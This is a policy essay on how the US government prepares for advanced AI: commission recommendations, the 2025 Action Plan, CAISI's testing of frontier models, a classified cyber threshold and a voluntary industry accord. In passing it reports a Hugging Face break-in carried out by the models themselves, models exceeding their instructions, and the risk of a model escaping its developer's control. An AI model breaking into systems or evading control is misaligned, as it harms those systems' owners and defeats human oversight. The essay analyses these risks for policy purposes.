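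Recursive self-improvement offers a better argument for urgency than the one the Commission made in 2024. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats it as central to the debate over controls on chips and computing power. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a country that is six months ahead could pull much further ahead, so even a short lead would be very valuable. But given Kokotajlo's warnings about automated AI research, this argument also makes the missing safety terms harder to excuse.

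### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not set up the program, and the Commission's own priorities soon changed. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that the Commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body to bring together the government's tools of economic statecraft. The Commission now wanted the country to reach quantum computing first, with a national goal for 2030.

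The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November 2026. Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program to Axios, were by then chair and vice chair. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the AI proposals among the report's 30 recommendations were about controlling what crosses the border and did not include a program to build AGI. The Commission wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone used Chinese open models in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data.

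It also proposed requiring companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. This addresses the same shortage as the DX rating, which the Commission proposed in 2024 and which would have put a government program ahead of American businesses. The proposal two years later would put American needs ahead of Chinese buyers, which is easier to defend and doesn't require anyone to decide what AGI is.

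The White House later made the same comparison for a different project, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order does not mention AGI. It tells the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, and to train AI models on that data for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The order gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

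The Genesis Mission is therefore a program for using AI in science, run largely through existing government-owned laboratories. The Commission wanted a program to build a new kind of AI, mostly inside private companies. The order is more modest, and officials can tell whether it is working by checking for results such as better materials. It also gives government scientists direct experience with advanced models, which partly addresses Durbin's concern. But the work depends on funding from Congress, and even if it succeeds, the country might still be unable to control AGI built by a company.

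Congress came closest to addressing that question in the defense act of December 2025, which ordered the Pentagon to create a steering committee. The committee must study the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess how far adversaries are pursuing it, and work out how the military could adopt such systems while keeping people able to override them. The commissioners had recommended a race in 2024 without publishing an assessment of the rival, and Congress was now asking for one. The committee's findings are due by the end of January 2027.

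## How the 2025 AI Action Plan treats preparedness

The White House agreed with the Commission that the United States was in a race, but it never adopted the Commission's crash program for AGI. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed an executive order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. The order (Federal Register, 2025) called for an action plan and a review of everything agencies had done under President Biden's main AI order. Three officials signed the plan six months later: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser.

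The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They contain more than 90 actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, and many are about deregulation, electricity, building permits and exports. Measures related to readiness appear in all three pillars, and no single official is in charge of them.

### How the plan defines success

The plan's introduction and three pillars never mention AGI or superintelligence, although several American companies were trying to build AGI. The introduction does promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and the passage on secure data centers mentions the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI could have in future.

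The White House defined success as winning the AI race. It argued that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the press release (White House, 2025). The plan compares this contest to the space race but describes no end point for AI as clear as putting an American on the Moon, so officials can't tell when the country has won or when it could safely slow down.

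The plan treats preparedness mostly as a way to help the United States win the AI race. It supports research into how models work because the military could then use AI in more situations where lives are at stake. It supports testing American models partly because they show what adversaries will soon have. Both are decent reasons, and the work would be useful whatever the motive, but they give agencies little reason to prepare for the possibility that the United States wins the race and then can't control the system it built. The plan's examples of risks from frontier models are cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and new security vulnerabilities, but not a model escaping its developer's control.

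The plan improves on the Commission's proposals in two ways. The intelligence agencies are to work with CAISI and others to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which would supply the assessment of the rival that the Commission left out. The plan also handles scarce computing power more carefully, by having the Defense Department arrange priority access with cloud companies for national emergencies. The Commission's DX rating would have pushed other customers back in peacetime too.

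### Research, incidents, data centers, biology and jobs

None of the plan's readiness measures has its own deadline or budget. The closest thing to a schedule is an instruction that CAISI hold meetings on testing methods at least twice a year. The plan also doesn't require agencies to report their progress to Congress, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what they have done.

The research measure is one of the better ones. The White House admitted that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to start a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program is to cover interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it misbehaves)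 and robustness (keeping a model reliable when somebody tries to trick it). Saunders's former team at OpenAI worked on closely related problems. The plan doesn't mention AGI, but that matters less here because the same research would help with AGI anyway.

The plan's lead agency for incidents is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. NIST is to work with industry on standards and equipment for the teams that respond when AI systems fail. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, and the Department of Homeland Security is to set up a center for sharing information about threats to AI security. These steps would help an agency respond to an attack on its own AI system. They would have helped less with the Hugging Face break-in,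 which the models themselves carried out and which no government rule required OpenAI to report.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added some deadlines. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It gave Homeland Security the same time to issue binding instructions on defending civilian agencies' systems. This is a sensible response to models that can find flaws quickly, since defenders need to fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. But participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary, and it is meant to handle software flaws, not reports of models exceeding their instructions.

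Under the plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to work with industry to write new technical standards for secure data centers. The White House wanted the data centers to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is the right threat to plan for, but the standards cover only data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies, and AI companies train and store their best models elsewhere. For those sites, the plan only calls for the Defense Department, Homeland Security and CAISI to "collaborate" with developers against hackers and insiders. It sets no minimum level of security that would have stopped the engineers Saunders described, who could have stolen GPT-4.

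The biosecurity measure is the strongest. It would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy custom-made DNA only from suppliers that compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The government can set this condition without regulating AI because it controls the funding. The plan asks for enforcement instead of letting institutions vouch for themselves, but it doesn't name an agency to do the enforcing. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is also to find a way for suppliers to share customer data, so that a suspicious buyer can't just go to another company. Buyers without federal funding could still use a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

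The Labor Department leads the work on jobs and is to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would publish regular analyses and plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis are to study hiring, job losses and wages with data they already collect, such as a Census survey of how many businesses use AI. The hub's scenario planning is the part of the plan that could most easily include AGI, since one scenario could be a system that does most paid work. But the introduction says that AI will improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, "not replacing it", and a hub analyst who took that as official policy would have trouble writing such a scenario.

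### CAISI's testing of frontier models

The plan gives CAISI a part in more than a dozen actions. It is to test American frontier models, look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones, check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, write testing guidelines for other agencies and help with most of the work described above. In November 2026, the Associated Press called the office "tiny" in a report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

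Because testing is voluntary, CAISI depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The five companies include most of the leading American developers, though not Meta.

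Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may also give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. If a model knows how to make a dangerous virus but refuses to explain it, a test of the public version would mostly measure how well the refusals hold up. The government also needs to know what the model could do without them, because anyone who steals its weights can train the refusals away.

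The office has good access for one with no legal power over developers, but a company could still release a model that did badly in a test.

The plan's argument that American models give a preview of foreign ones has also weakened since 2025. If Chinese developers are only months behind, the government has only that long to act on the results of a test.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall, the director when the May agreements came out, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the office in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Without such a law, an administration can more easily reorganize the office or let it shrink.

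The White House then moved closer to running CAISI. In October, The Information reported a plan to bring three senior CAISI officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time Fall started, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press added that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader.

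The move has some merit. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems, and a small office may get more done with direct access to the president's advisers. But those advisers also want American companies to win the AI race, and a test that delays an American release works against that goal. CAISI's evaluators are more likely to report problems if their careers don't depend on people who would rather not hear about them. Publishing the results would have been a partial safeguard, because outside researchers could have checked them.

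### The classified threshold

In the June 2026 order, Trump also created a separate process for testing frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks. The NSA's director makes the main decision, which is how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. NIST's director is only one of the officials the agencies must consult, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

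The Action Plan had already called for testing frontier models with their developers, so *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) goes a bit far in treating the later order as a reversal. The order would add a threshold, a time window and an agency with far more resources than CAISI. But it also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

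The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses wouldn't meet it, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to find out. The timing is also a weakness, because the 30 days come before a company shares its model with others, while automated AI research, Kokotajlo's main concern, would happen inside the company. A developer with no plans to release a powerful model could use it for months to build the next one without triggering the order's 30-day period.

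The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still couldn't establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary system can work like licensing if companies think they would lose the government's goodwill by refusing to take part, but outsiders can't judge whether this one does while its terms are secret.

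Some secrecy makes sense, because a public list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts this but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have security clearances and don't take money from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would take extra time and staff, but it would let an independent organization examine the tests without making them public.

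### The case for light rules, and the accord of September 2026

The administration has consistently made the same argument against going further. In a speech that the Action Plan quotes, Vice President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze a very promising technology. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeated that onerous rules hinder America's ability to lead. Vance had a point about incumbents, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a startup. The argument is weaker against testing frontier models, because the few companies that can afford to build them are the incumbents.

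On 29 September 2026, after the break-ins had raised pressure to act, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance again preferred working with the companies to regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep models from hacking other systems, and accept outside audits. Under the accord, an independent committee of each company's board reviews reports on the company's internal controls.

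These commitments are useful, and some resemble what Toner and Saunders had asked Congress to require. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while opposing federal legislation. He said outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, which is a strange argument for an agreement that relies on outside audits. Duball also noted a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, a company's internal controls can fail even when its employees raise concerns beforehand.

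Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the danger was strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race dynamics that push developers into unsafe decisions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as "a start". Trump preferred to rely on the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who misused AI. Those agencies can pursue a criminal after an attack, but they are less suited to noticing that a company's own model has become dangerous.

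On the same day, Trump signed an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In a poll on his social network, 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored the new name over "superior intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

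Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" makes it harder for the government to discuss AGI. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), so officials who want to warn about AI far more capable than any human now have to find another word for it. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress. Unless the draft narrows the term, a federal report on "super intelligence" could be about ordinary software, such as a chatbot that answers questions on tax forms.
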